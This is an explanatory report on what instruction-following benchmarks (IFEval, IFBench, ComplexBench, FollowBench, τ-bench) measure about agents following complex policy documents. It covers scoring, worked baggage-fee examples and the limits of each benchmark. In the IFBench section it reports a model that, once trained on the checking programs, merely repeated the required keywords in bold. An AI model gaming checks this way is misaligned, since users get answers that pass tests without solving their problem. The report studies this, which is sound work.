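# What IFEval, ComplexBench, AgentIF and τ-bench can and cannot measure about following complex policies

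## Policy documents and what a test of policy-following must measure

A policy document sets out the rules, procedures and facts that an AI agent must follow when it serves users, much like the manual in a call centre. Companies use these agents, which are programs built around large language models, for routine business such as changing bookings and issuing refunds. An airline's policy document might cover which tickets a customer can change, when the airline owes a refund and how many suitcases a passenger can bring for free.

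Researchers use benchmarks, which are sets of test items with a scoring method, to test how well models follow rules. Four are widely cited. IFEval consists of short writing instructions that a program can check. ComplexBench combines several requirements in one instruction, AgentIF uses long instructions from real agents, and τ-bench has an agent deal with simulated customers under a written policy. Each covers part of what an agent does when it follows a policy, so this section first describes the whole process, using one rule as an example.

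### How a policy reaches the model

A language model does not by default contain a particular company's rules, so the developer supplies them in the prompt, the text the model receives as input. They usually go in the system prompt, a standing text that comes before the customer's first message. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), the airline agent's system prompt is the policy, and the agent also has functions for looking up a customer or cancelling a reservation. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, part of the documentation for the company's Claude models, the software merges the developer's system prompt and the function descriptions into a single system prompt. The baggage rule, the description of the booking function and the customer's request therefore all reach the model as one long text.

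That text can be very long. In *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate that policy prompts in industry already reach about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or some 37,000 English words at the usual rate of three-quarters of a word per token. They note that exact numbers are unavailable because companies treat their system prompts as proprietary. Several members of the team work at Amazon, so the figure may rest on direct knowledge, but they name no company and describe no sample, so it is little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate. Even so, 50,000 tokens is far longer than the test policies in τ-bench, where the team reports that Claude 4 Sonnet already makes serious mistakes with policies as short as 1,000 tokens.

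A developer could try to avoid the length of a full policy by retrieving only the rules that bear on each request. In the conference version of their work, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a small trial of this idea using GraphRAG, a retrieval system that indexes a text by the people, things and concepts in it. They indexed two policies and tried 50 customer queries on each, and the system answered none of the 100 correctly. The researchers suspect that it misses rules only weakly linked to the words of the query. For example, a request to book a ticket does not mention membership status, yet the baggage allowance depends on it. A trial of one retrieval system on two policies cannot settle whether retrieval works, but the difficulty looks general, because an agent often cannot know that a rule matters until it has looked something up.

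### The agent loop

A language model produces only text. To act, it makes tool calls, which are structured requests to run a function. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. Outside code runs the function and adds the result to the conversation, where the model can use it for the next step.

Liu and colleagues write this loop down formally. Let *q* be the customer's request, *I* a general instruction and *P* the policy document. At step *t* the model receives the history *h*ₜ, which contains *q*, *I*, *P* and all the reasoning, actions and results so far. It then produces a piece of reasoning *r*ₜ and an action *a*ₜ, and the function *g* behind that action returns an observation *o*ₜ:

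(*r*ₜ, *a*ₜ) = LLM(*h*ₜ), *o*ₜ = *g*(*a*ₜ)

The loop runs until the agent resolves the request or reaches its step limit. The full record of the attempt is called its trajectory. The model receives the whole history at every step, so it always has access to the policy and to any mistakes it has already made.

In this version the customer states everything at the outset. Liu and colleagues chose it to keep the erratic behaviour of simulated customers out of their measurements. Yao and colleagues' agents can reason, call a tool, or send the customer a message and wait for the reply. A second language model, known as a user simulator, plays the customer. Yao and colleagues' airline policy forbids the agent to send a message and make a tool call at the same time, so the agent alternates between them.

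Under that policy, the number of free checked bags each passenger gets depends on the cabin and on the membership tier of the customer who makes the booking. Each extra bag costs $50.

| Booking customer | Basic economy | Economy | Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular member | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Silver member | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Gold member | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose a silver member wants to book economy seats for two passengers, with three checked bags each. The agent asks for the customer's user ID and calls the function that returns the customer's profile. The profile contains the word "silver", which the customer may never have mentioned. After finding a flight, the agent has to pick the silver row and the economy column, which gives two free bags per passenger. Two passengers have four free bags between them, they are bringing six, and so two bags are payable:

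fee = 50 × max(0, 6 − 2 × 2) = 100 dollars

The agent then lists the booking details, waits for an explicit yes, and calls the booking function with six bags in total and two to be paid for.

A mistake at any step produces a fee that looks just as reasonable. Reading the regular member's row by mistake gives $200, and reading the business column gives no fee. Someone who assumed that the allowance always rises by one bag per tier would expect gold members in business class to get four bags, but they get three. Yao and colleagues built some rules into the software's functions, so that an attempt to pay with a card missing from the customer's profile returns an error message. But they left the agent to fill in the number of payable bags, and the booking goes through even if that number is wrong.

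Liu and colleagues include a trajectory in which Claude 4 Sonnet makes this kind of mistake. A silver member with an economy ticket and one checked bag asks for a different return flight and a second bag. The agent looks up the profile, finds the reservation and changes the flights correctly. It then charges $50 to a gift card for the second bag, although silver members in economy get two bags free. The agent's first tool call had already returned the customer's tier. Its messages suggest that it interpreted "each extra baggage" in the policy as any bag added to the reservation, when the phrase refers to bags above the allowance.

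### Four types of specification

In the same trajectory, the agent did follow the rule that requires the customer's consent before any change. It first listed the changes, with a total of $109, and the customer said yes, although the price was wrong. A single pass or fail verdict on the whole attempt would not show that the agent followed one rule and broke the other.

Liu and colleagues divide the contents of a policy document into four types of specification. The first is factual, such as the statement that a refund arrives within five to seven business days. The agent has no decision to make and only has to reproduce the fact when a customer asks. It fails if it forgets the number or invents another. A tester can check this by asking for the fact.

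Behavioural specifications require or forbid certain conduct regardless of the task. For example, an agent may have to get an explicit yes before any change to the booking database. It may be able to recite this rule and still skip the step on the ninth turn of a long conversation. The resulting booking can be identical whether or not the agent asked, so a tester has to check the order of messages and tool calls.

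The remaining two types are conditional and determine which steps the agent takes. In a simple conditional specification, the agent checks one fact, as in the rule that it can cancel only a whole trip that the customer has not yet flown. A complex conditional specification has nested or multiple branches. In the standard example, the baggage rule, the agent checks the customer's tier, then the cabin, then whether the number of bags exceeds the allowance. An agent can remember the whole rule and behave properly towards the customer but still take the wrong branch. A tester has to vary the facts of the case to find such errors, because an agent that handles silver members in economy correctly may make mistakes with gold members in business class.

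Liu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to training. They want models to learn a policy so that it no longer has to be in the prompt. They generate different training material for each type: paraphrases and questions for facts, model demonstrations for conduct, and many simulated cases for conditions.

The types are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest, at least for a language model. The team had one, Qwen3-32B, sort the contents of τ-bench's policies and compared the result with their own labels. They scored it by F1, which falls both when the model misses a specification and when it assigns one wrongly. The model scored 100% on complex conditions and 87.5% on simple ones, but 75% on facts and 66.7% on conduct, where it found only 55% of the specifications. The perfect score means little because the team says each of these policies typically has only one or two specifications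 that govern the workflow. The low score for conduct matters more, because anyone who relies on a model to list the rules a test should cover may leave out many rules that the final booking doesn't reflect.

### Four questions to ask of a benchmark

Liu and colleagues compare existing benchmarks in a table, and four questions drawn from its columns are useful for judging any of them.

If a benchmark executes tools, the agent in the baggage case has to find out that the customer is a silver member, and a badly formed request has consequences. Otherwise, the test writer has to put the tier in the prompt. The item then still tests the arithmetic, but it no longer tests whether the agent realises that it needs to look up the tier or can do so.

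Recording the length of a test's policy in tokens is more useful than recording only whether the policy is long. Finding a baggage rule is a small part of the work in a 1,000-token policy, but could be most of it in a 50,000-token one. Good results on the short policy therefore don't show, without further evidence, that a model would do well on the long one.

The number of tasks limits how detailed the results can be. τ-bench has 50 airline tasks, so each task moves the score of a single run by two percentage points. The baggage table alone has nine cells, so even if all 50 tasks tested it, there would be only five or six tasks per cell.

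The last question is whether the benchmark characterises complexity or controls it. A benchmark characterises complexity if it labels its items by kind or degree of complexity, and controls it if it can change one kind of complexity while holding the others fixed.

Suppose a researcher collects thirty airline policies, sorts them by workflow depth (the number of nested if-else levels an agent must resolve to apply a rule), and finds that agents do worse on the deeper ones. This is characterised complexity. The result is useful, but it does not show that depth caused the failures. Airlines with intricate rules probably also write longer documents, offer more services and use more unusual terms, any of which could explain the failures.

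Suppose a researcher takes one policy and writes its baggage rule in three versions. In the shallowest, silver members get two free bags and everyone else gets one. In the middle version, the allowance also depends on cabin class, and in the deepest it also depends on whether the flight is domestic or international. To keep the document the same length, the researcher offsets each addition by cutting words from a passage on lounge opening hours that no test case uses. The tools and customers also stay the same. If agents fail more often on the deeper versions, the rule itself is the cause. Liu and colleagues built CC-Gen to generate policies and tasks at chosen levels of complexity in this way.

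This kind of control is still limited by how complexity is measured. If the deepest version keeps three tiers and three cabins, it has eighteen separate allowances, compared with two in the shallowest, so the number of branches grows with depth. Liu and colleagues count branching as part of workflow complexity, but for simplicity they measure only depth.

A rule's depth can also depend on how someone writes it down. Liu and colleagues' instructions for their sorting model include a rule about in-flight meals that depends on whether the flight is international, whether a domestic flight lasts more than three hours, and the cabin. The rule has three levels when drawn as a tree, but it needs five tests in a row when written as a chain of "else if" clauses, and the instructions label it level five. Two researchers could therefore label the same rule differently without either making a mistake,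 so anyone comparing "deep" items across two benchmarks first needs to know how each team counted.

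## IFEval: short prompts checked by a program

IFEval is the oldest of the four benchmarks and has no nested rules. Each item is a short writing request with one to three requirements that a simple program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023, *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*) designed it to avoid relying on human graders, who are slow and expensive and may disagree, or on a language model, which costs less but can misjudge another model's answers.

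### Building the prompts

A constraint is one requirement that a response or action must satisfy. Zhou and colleagues defined 25 types of constraint in nine groups. Some govern vocabulary, such as including a given keyword, avoiding certain words or using one letter a set number of times. Others set the length, language, capitalisation or layout, ban commas, or require the response to end with an exact phrase. The team chose types that they thought were either easy to verify or common in real applications.

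Zhou and colleagues saw two problems with making prompts by simply adding several constraints to the end of a base request, such as "write an essay". Constraints combined at random can contradict each other, as when one requires five paragraphs and another requires fewer than 20 words. And if every prompt words a constraint identically, a model may do well because it has learned that wording.

They therefore built the prompts in four steps. They first appended one to three randomly chosen constraints to each base prompt. Then they gave a language model a few worked examples and had it pick out illogical prompts, which they removed. They used the same technique to rephrase the remaining prompts, and finally checked and edited every prompt by hand. This left 541 prompts, one of which asks for a cover letter for a job at a tech company that uses the word "the" at most once.

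IFEval's prompts contain about 1.5 constraints each, or some 800 in total, which averages more than 30 per type. Each prompt accounts for about 0.2 percentage points of the overall score, compared with about 2 for each airline task in τ-bench.

### Strict and loose scoring

For each type of constraint, a short program takes the response and the instruction and returns true or false. Zhou and colleagues write this as is_followed(*resp*, *inst*) and call the result the strict score.

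The strict check can reject a response that any reader would accept. Suppose the prompt requires an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model puts "I do like the cake" in bold. Markdown, a common way of formatting plain text, marks bold with two asterisks on each side of the words. The program searches for the exact phrase and returns false because there are asterisks in the middle of it.

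The loose score corrects for this by running the same check on several edited copies of the response:

is_followed_loose(*resp*, *inst*) = true if is_followed(transformₜ(*resp*), *inst*) is true for at least one *t*

The program can make three edits to the response. It can remove formatting marks such as asterisks, which is enough for the email about the cake to pass. It can also remove the first line, in case it is a remark like "Sure, here it is:", and the last line, in case it is something like "Hope it helps." Applying or omitting each edit gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 transformations, including the one that leaves the response unchanged.

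Loose scoring can also wrongly pass a response. If the limit is 300 words and a model writes 310, the response passes as long as its first line has at least ten words. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

They report both scores at two levels. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual constraints that the model followed, and prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts in which it followed all of them. A response that meets two constraints out of three adds two successes and one failure to the instruction-level count, but the whole prompt counts as a failure. These were the results at launch, in per cent:

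| Measure | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 S |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level, strict | 76.89 | 43.07 |
| Prompt-level, loose | 79.30 | 46.95 |
| Instruction-level, strict | 83.57 | 55.76 |
| Instruction-level, loose | 85.37 | 59.11 |

PaLM 2 S was the small version of Google's PaLM 2, and Zhou and colleagues warn against a direct comparison because the two models differ so much in size. The figures are now out of date. By June 2026, the leaderboard site LLM Stats listed 95.0% for Qwen3.5-27B, a model whose weights anyone can download.

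Prompt-level accuracy is the more relevant measure for policy documents, because breaking one rule can mean mishandling a customer's case. It also falls quickly as constraints are added. If GPT-4 had an independent 83.57% chance of following each constraint, it would follow all the constraints in a prompt with three 58% of the time, and in a prompt with twelve only 12% of the time. Real failures are not independent, so these numbers are only an illustration, but they show that a good score on one or two constraints is weak evidence that a model can handle a case with a dozen.

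### What a check on the response alone leaves out

The checking program takes only the response and the instruction as input. That is enough to check a word count, but not to check whether an airline owes a refund, which may depend on the fare, the date of purchase and who cancelled the flight. The same approval message could be right for one customer and wrong for another, and the program couldn't distinguish the two cases. It also couldn't check whether the agent made the tool call that pays the refund.

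IFEval's constraints are easy to check but cover few policy rules, because Zhou and colleagues needed ones that a program could verify from the text alone, and these mostly concern the text's form. Among the four types of specification that Liu and colleagues distinguish, such a check could handle some facts, for example by searching a reply for "five to seven business days", and a few rules of conduct, such as a required language. It could not confirm that the agent obtained consent before changing a booking, or that it chose the right branch of the baggage rule. A program can check both if it also receives the customer's record and the log of tool calls, but this requires building a database, a set of tools and a simulated customer for every task, as Yao and colleagues did for τ-bench.

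In *AGENTIF*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025) give the average length of an IFEval prompt as 36 words in their comparison of benchmarks and 45 in their introduction. Even a short policy of 1,000 tokens is about 20 times as long. They also found that IFEval has no constraints on tool use and none that apply only under a stated condition. Zhou and colleagues filtered out contradictions, so a model never has to decide which of two instructions prevails. Policies often require that decision. For example, an airline may refuse refunds on its cheapest tickets except when it cancels the flight itself, and the agent has to know that the exception takes precedence.

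IFEval also does not score the main task. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requests the name, location and year, with a limit of 487 words. The program checks only the word limit, so "I don't know" would pass.

The benchmark is still worth using. Anyone can run it by generating 541 responses, and the same responses always receive the same scores. Its programs make mistakes, as the cake example shows, but anyone can read the code and find them. When a model is used as a judge, its errors are harder to trace and can be frequent. The judge in *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) had an F1 score of only 0.73 against human annotators. IFEval's results for each instruction type are also useful to developers, and some types matter directly for agents. A model that cannot keep its output in JSON, a standard format for structured data, is also likely to produce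 malformed tool calls.

### IFBench and training for the test

Developers can use IFEval's checking programs for training as well as testing. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several responses to a prompt, a program scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues suspected that models had become good at IFEval's 25 types of instruction without becoming good at following precise instructions in general, so they built IFBench to test this (*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, 2025).

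IFBench keeps the program checks and the strict and loose scores but has 58 new types of constraint. For example, a response may have to use only words whose length is a prime number, or contain two statements for every question it asks. Pyatkin and colleagues attached most of these constraints to unpublished user requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and had people confirm that each constraint suited its request. The final set has 300 prompts.

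Tülu 3 8B, a small open model, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. Much larger models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval, learning its constraint types rather than the general skill of following constraints. But the researchers also chose some of the new constraints because they were difficult, and writing in words of prime length is harder than leaving out commas. The gap between the two scores therefore reflects both overfitting and harder constraints.

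Their training experiments are better evidence. In one, they trained a model on IFEval's types but with different numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. The model did worse than one trained on the same range as the test, so part of what it had learned applied only to the numbers in its training data. In another, they added more and more of IFEval's 25 types to a training set of 29 new ones. The model's IFEval score was highest when all 25 were included, while its IFBench score changed less.

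Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) later reported more mixed results in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*. They trained two small models on material derived from 433 IFEval prompts and tested them on the other 108. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 71.2% to 90.7% on those 108 prompts, but only from 26.5% to 32.0% on IFBench. Llama 3.1 8B, trained by the same method, gained 7.4 points on IFEval and 13.9 on IFBench. Practice on IFEval can carry over to new constraints, but we can't tell how much from the IFEval score alone. Policy rules differ from IFEval's constraints far more than IFBench's constraints do.

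Training on the checks can also damage the rest of the answer. Pyatkin and colleagues trained an earlier stage of Tülu 3 8B on IFEval's constraint types and new ones of their own, using the checking programs' results as the reward. Its score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, but fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality. One prompt asked which price cut would maximise a flower shop's profit, with added constraints on keywords, length and highlighting. The over-trained model just repeated a string of the required keywords in bold.

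Adding a second reward for general quality brought the AlpacaEval 2 score back up to 31.6, but the IFBench score was then only 30%. A customer service agent with the equivalent failure would format its reply perfectly without solving the customer's problem.

### More turns, more languages and unusual requests

*Multi-IF* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends IFEval to conversations. It uses IFEval's prompts as opening messages and adds two more turns, each with a further constraint drawn from IFEval's types. Many of the English conversations are also translated into seven other languages, for a total of 4,501 conversations. Constraints accumulate, so a model told in the first turn to avoid commas must still avoid them in the third. The average score of o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model, fell from 87.7% in the first turn to 70.7% in the third. The drop was about eight points in English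 and about thirty in Russian.

Some of this decline is simple arithmetic, since later turns have more constraints to break. To look for forgetting as such, He and colleagues calculated an instruction forgetting ratio:

IFR = 100 × (constraints followed in one turn but broken in the next) ÷ (constraints followed in the first of those turns)

Stronger models generally had lower ratios, and o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini also corrected about a quarter of their earlier failures in later turns. Within the IFEval family, Multi-IF comes closest to testing a standing policy rule, such as a duty to ask for consent on the ninth turn as well as the first. But it also excludes conversations with conflicting instructions, so it does not test which instruction takes precedence either.

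*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) replaces IFEval's program checks with a language model grader. Its 1,012 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, go against habits models acquire in training. One type asks for code without comments, and another poses ten easy questions and requires the model to get exactly five right. The grader was 88% accurate before the team tuned it and 98% accurate afterwards. Its initial 12% error rate was larger than the two-point gap between o3-high and GPT-5-high on the English questions.

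Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct ranked fifth on IFEval but fifteenth on this test. The skill matters for policies because an agent trained to be obliging may have to refuse a sympathetic customer. But Zhang and colleagues compare their questions to the puzzles in an IQ test and don't claim that the questions have practical meaning.

Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 each add a feature that policies also have. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (Xiao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tests models that read images. In some items, a task printed in the image conflicts with the user's request, which is only to transcribe the text. A program passes the model's output if it is nearly identical to the printed words. These items test precedence, but the user's request always takes priority.

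Goldstein and colleagues' LIFT-Bench has models draft documents in which many constraints apply to only one section. For example, one section must be in German, but the next need not be. Programs check some constraints, and a language model judges the others, including whether each section covers the required content. The team can also add constraints while keeping the topics and outlines fixed, which varies complexity in a controlled way, although it also lengthens the prompt. On short documents, GPT-5 nano's score fell from 0.71 with the fewest constraints per section to 0.47 with the most, while GPT-5.5's fell only from 0.97 to 0.93.

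None of these successors tests the rules that decide a customer's case. In LIFT-Bench, the prompt states that a section of the document must be in German, but an agent has to look up a passenger's membership tier to determine whether they get two free bags.

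## ComplexBench: constraints joined in sequences and branches

Unlike IFEval, ComplexBench includes instructions with branches, which require one thing if a condition holds and another if it does not. Either branch may contain a further condition. In *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024) argued that earlier tests mostly checked whether a model could meet several constraints at once, and did not measure how it handled constraints that depend on each other. They sampled 600 requests from a chat service with over a million daily users, half from individuals and half from businesses and researchers. Requests from individuals were fairly simple in structure, while those from businesses and researchers more often had branches and nested conditions, as policy documents do.

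### Constraints and how they combine

Wen and colleagues sort constraints into four types, which they divide into 19 dimensions. Lexical constraints (two dimensions) concern particular words, such as required keywords. Format constraints (eight) cover features such as length, punctuation and JSON output. Semantic constraints (four) set the topic, style, sentiment or character. Utility constraints (five) concern the answer as a whole, including whether it is factually correct and completes the main task. A reply of "I don't know", which can pass in IFEval, would therefore usually fail in ComplexBench.

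Composition types describe how the parts of an instruction fit together:

| Composition type | What the response must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single | Meet one constraint | Summarise this news story |
| And | Meet several constraints at once | Summarise it in bullet points, within 100 words |
| Chain | Complete several tasks in order | Give the year of the Mona Lisa, then its background, then its impact |
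| Selection | Follow the branch whose condition holds | Describe a painting in English if it contains an animal, otherwise in Chinese |

Selection is the closest to a policy rule. It has branches *B*₁ to *B*ₘ with expected outputs *Y*₁ to *Y*ₘ, and a function *S* that takes the condition and returns the number of the correct branch, so the expected output is *Y*_S(cond). In the airline's baggage rule, the condition would be the customer's tier and cabin, and each cell of the allowance table would be a branch.

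A branch or task can contain another composition. In one instruction, the model must decide whether a user's comment is positive or negative and, if it is negative, whether the product itself is the reason. ComplexBench's nesting depth is the maximum depth of these compositions, which differs from workflow depth. A Chain in which one task has two simultaneous requirements has a nesting depth of two but no if-else branch.

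The model also has no tools, so it must work out whether a condition is met from the prompt or from general knowledge, such as the fact that the Mona Lisa shows no animal.

### Questions that depend on other questions

Twelve college students wrote the 1,150 instructions in Chinese, mostly by adapting real requests and items from earlier benchmarks. The team later machine-translated the instructions into English and corrected the translations by hand. The students also wrote a yes-or-no question for each constraint, each Chain and each Selection, such as "Is the response in English?" There are 5,306 questions, about 4.6 per instruction.

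GPT-4-1106, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, answers the questions that require judgement. For questions that a program can check, a language model first copies out the relevant part of the response, and the program then checks that part. One instruction asks for an example of at most 200 words, followed by an article of about 500 words attacking it. A word count of the whole response wouldn't show whether the example met its limit, so the model extracts the example and the program counts its words.

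The last step is dependency aggregation. If *r*_q is the first verdict on question *q* (1 for yes, 0 for no) and Dep(*q*) is the set of questions it depends on, the final verdict is:

*r*′_q = 1 if *r*_q = 1 and *r*_p = 1 for every *p* in Dep(*q*), otherwise 0

Suppose a shop asks a model to answer a customer's review. If the review is a complaint, the model must apologise formally in under 100 words and end with the shop's phone number. Otherwise, it must write a long, chatty thank-you note. The review is a complaint, but the model writes a short, formal thank-you note that ends with the phone number.

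| Question | First verdict | After aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model choose the apology branch? | No | No |
| Is the reply under 100 words? | Yes | No |
| Is the tone formal? | Yes | No |
| Does it end with the phone number? | Yes | No |
| **Score** | **3 of 4** | **0 of 4** |

The second score is more useful for judging an agent, because a well-written approval doesn't help an airline that should have refused the refund. In a Chain, later tasks likewise depend on whether the model completed the earlier ones.

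The benchmark's overall score is the share of all questions that are still marked yes after aggregation. A response that takes the correct branch but breaks one of three constraints gets three-quarters of the credit. IFEval's instruction-level accuracy gives partial credit in the same way. GPT-4's score of 0.800 means that it failed 20% of the questions, although Wen and colleagues describe it as failing to complete 20% of complex instructions. The share of instructions with at least one failure is probably much higher.

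The ComplexBench paper compares its automatic verdicts with human grades of five models' responses to 200 instructions. The two agreed on 87.82% of questions. On the 17% of questions that a program could settle, agreement was 95.36%, compared with 82.02% when the language model judged them unaided. People also chose the better response in each of 500 pairs, with ties allowed. The automatic scores matched their choices in 61.4% of pairs, or 57.4% without dependency aggregation. Picking one of the three options at random would match a third of the time.

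The judging is therefore good enough to separate models whose scores are far apart, but less reliable when scores are close. Claude 3 Opus scored 0.788 overall, 0.012 below GPT-4-1106, which graded its own answers. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a judge model may favour its own writing.

### Results from 2024

For each group of instructions, the table gives GPT-4-1106's scores, the number of instructions and their average length. Instructions in groups with Chain or Selection may also contain And.

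| Composition | Nesting depth | Instructions | Average characters | GPT-4-1106 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| And | 1 | 475 | 279 | 0.881 |
| Chain | 1 | 70 | 352 | 0.787 |
| Chain | 2 | 170 | 487 | 0.759 |
| Selection | 1 | 80 | 753 | 0.815 |
| Selection | 2 | 224 | 664 | 0.772 |
| Selection | 3 or more | 46 | 1,410 | 0.694 |
| Selection and Chain | 2 | 30 | 440 | 0.802 |
| Selection and Chain | 3 or more | 55 | 399 | 0.626 |

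These figures are dated, since the best of the 15 models tested is several generations old, but comparing them with IFEval scores is still useful. Llama 3 70B scored higher than GPT-4 on IFEval (78.9% to 75.4%) but lower on ComplexBench (0.757 to 0.800). Most of the ComplexBench gap came from instructions with complex compositions, so a good IFEval score was not enough to predict how well a model would handle them.

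Wen and colleagues suspected that Selection is difficult both because a model must choose the right branch and because the other branches can interfere when it carries that branch out. They tested whether splitting instructions into steps over several turns would help. GPT-3.5's overall score fell from 0.682 to 0.652, perhaps because early mistakes carried over into later turns.

*Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (Tencent's UTU Team, 2025) reports more success with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The team used human-made decompositions to remove the parts of each instruction that did not apply, and the model answered in one step. Its overall score rose from 74.5% to 76.3%, and its average on Selection rose from 65.7% to 70.5%. That fits the suspicion about interference, although the two experiments also used different models and judges.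 A deployed agent would have to identify the irrelevant branches itself.

### The coherent test

A model can take the correct branch by luck or by always choosing the same position. In the students' original two-branch instructions, the first branch was correct about 70% of the time, so a model that always took it would have been right that often. The students therefore wrote extra versions of these instructions, changing the condition but not the branches, until the first and second branches were correct equally often. For example, they replaced the Mona Lisa with a painting of a galloping horse, which made the English branch correct instead of the Chinese one.

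The coherent test uses these versions as a group. A model passes a group only if every question about every version ends with a yes:

coherent score = (groups in which all versions are fully correct) ÷ (all groups)

On instructions with nested Selections, GPT-4 passed 14.9% of groups, and the smaller models passed none. With a single layer of Selection, stronger models' scores fell less than weaker models' scores when the team graded whole groups instead of separate instructions.

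An agent that applies the baggage rule needs this kind of consistency. But the coherent score, like IFEval's prompt-level accuracy, falls quickly as more answers have to be right at once. GPT-4 passed 88.1% of the questions on And. A model with an independent 88.1% chance of passing each question would pass a group of three instructions with five questions each only 15% of the time. The judge also disagrees with people on about one question in eight, so even a faultless model would probably fail some groups. The 14.9% shows that GPT-4 was unreliable across a whole set of branches, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 misunderstood most of them.

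### Why the scores do not isolate depth

GPT-4's score on Selection falls from 0.815 to 0.694 as nesting gets deeper. But the students wrote different instructions for each depth, and these also differ in length. Selection instructions average 753 characters at depth one, 664 at depth two and 1,410 at depth three or more. The lowest score therefore comes from the longest instructions, and a model that handled long prompts poorly would show the same fall even if nesting had no effect on it.

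Instruction length cannot fully explain why scores fall with depth. Among instructions with both Selection and Chain, the deepest are slightly shorter than those at depth two, yet GPT-4 scored 0.626 on the deepest and 0.802 on those at depth two. However, the deepest also have more constraints, averaging 5.3 compared with 3.6. The kind of constraint matters too. Across the 15 models, the average pass rate was 84.5% for constraints on topic but only 40.9% for constraints on length, so models would score badly on a group of instructions with many length limits at any depth. And because the students had to make every instruction challenging for most models, they may have made the shallow ones difficult in some other way.

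A further breakdown of GPT-3.5's results shows that such differences matter. It scored 0.377 on instructions with two Selections and no other composition, but 0.515 on instructions with two Selections and an And. An extra requirement should not make the same instruction easier, so the two sets probably differ in other ways, or are so small that chance explains the gap. The deepest groups in the main table hold only 46 and 55 instructions, so their scores have wide margins of error. One small model, Qwen1.5-7B, scored higher on deeper Selection instructions, rising from 0.519 to 0.564 to 0.570.

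Dependency aggregation also lowers the scores of nested instructions, since a failure on an early question cancels later ones. Suppose again that a model has an independent 88.1% chance of passing each question. With one question about the branch and two that depend on it, its expected score is:

(0.881 + 2 × 0.881²) ÷ 3 = 0.811

With two nested branch questions and two more below them, the expected score is 0.756, and with three of each it is 0.691. GPT-4's actual scores on Selection were 0.815, 0.772 and 0.694. The close match is partly luck, since real failures are not independent and nesting depth is not the number of conditions. But it shows that GPT-4 could have produced these scores even if branches were no harder for it than ordinary constraints. The same calculation does not work for GPT-3.5. Its And score of 0.845 predicts about 0.69 on instructions with two nested Selections, but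 it scored only 0.377.

ComplexBench therefore describes complexity by depth but does not control depth. It does control the condition, because the versions in a coherent-test group share the same branches. Comparing versions within a group can show whether a model handles one branch better than another, but not how depth affects performance, because every version has the same depth.

Newer benchmarks with branches have partly filled this gap. Models in *CCR-Bench* (2026) did worse on 19 tasks with nested workflows than on 36 without, though this again compares different tasks. *Video-IFBench* (2026), which tests instructions about videos, makes a similar comparison by depth, in which Gemini 3 Pro's pass rate falls from 64.6% on trees with 2 to 4 levels to 55.6% on trees with 8 to 14. But it also reports controlled tests on instructions with three conditions and an "else". One test kept the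 correct branch and varied the number of false ones, and another varied the correct branch's position. Qwen3.5-397B passed 76.5% of instructions when the correct branch came first and 52.9% when it came third. Without its reasoning mode, its pass rate fell from 70.6% to 29.4%. All four percentages are multiples of one-seventeenth, so the set may contain as few as 17 instructions. Even so, such large drops suggest that Wen and colleagues were right to balance the positions.

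### Adding constraints one at a time

FollowBench controls more than ComplexBench does, but the variable it changes is the number of constraints. *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) starts from a simple request and adds one constraint at each of five levels. "Recommend 5 films to me" becomes a request for five Chinese films, then for five Chinese films released before 1990. The underlying request stays the same, and in most groups so does the type of constraint. GPT-4 met all the constraints in 84.7% of instructions at level one and 61.9% at level five.

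This design removes many of the differences between ComplexBench's groups, because each instruction has a simpler version of itself for comparison. The levels still differ in other ways, since the text gets longer and each new constraint may be easier or harder than the last. GPT-4 did better at level four (73.9%) than at level three (70.8%). Its failures at one level carried over to later levels only 42.2% of the time, although the later instructions contain all the earlier constraints.

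*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) argues that the number of constraints cannot measure load in tests like these, because all the constraints apply to the same text and each one makes the others harder to meet. In a coding test it cites, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept every line within 79 characters 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, but only 2% of the time when there were five others. The data cannot show how much of the drop came from a limit on how many rules the model can follow and how much came from the task becoming harder.

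Kutomanov's alternative uses rules that each replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so no rule affects how another applies. GPT-4o mini could follow about 37 of these rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. This gives a cleaner count of how many rules a model can follow, but the task is even less like following a policy.

### Hundreds of instructions without a branch

IFScale tests many more instructions at once. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked models to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 specified words. The task and the kind of instruction stayed the same. At each count, the team drew five random sets of words and balanced them for difficulty, so that larger sets would not also contain harder words.

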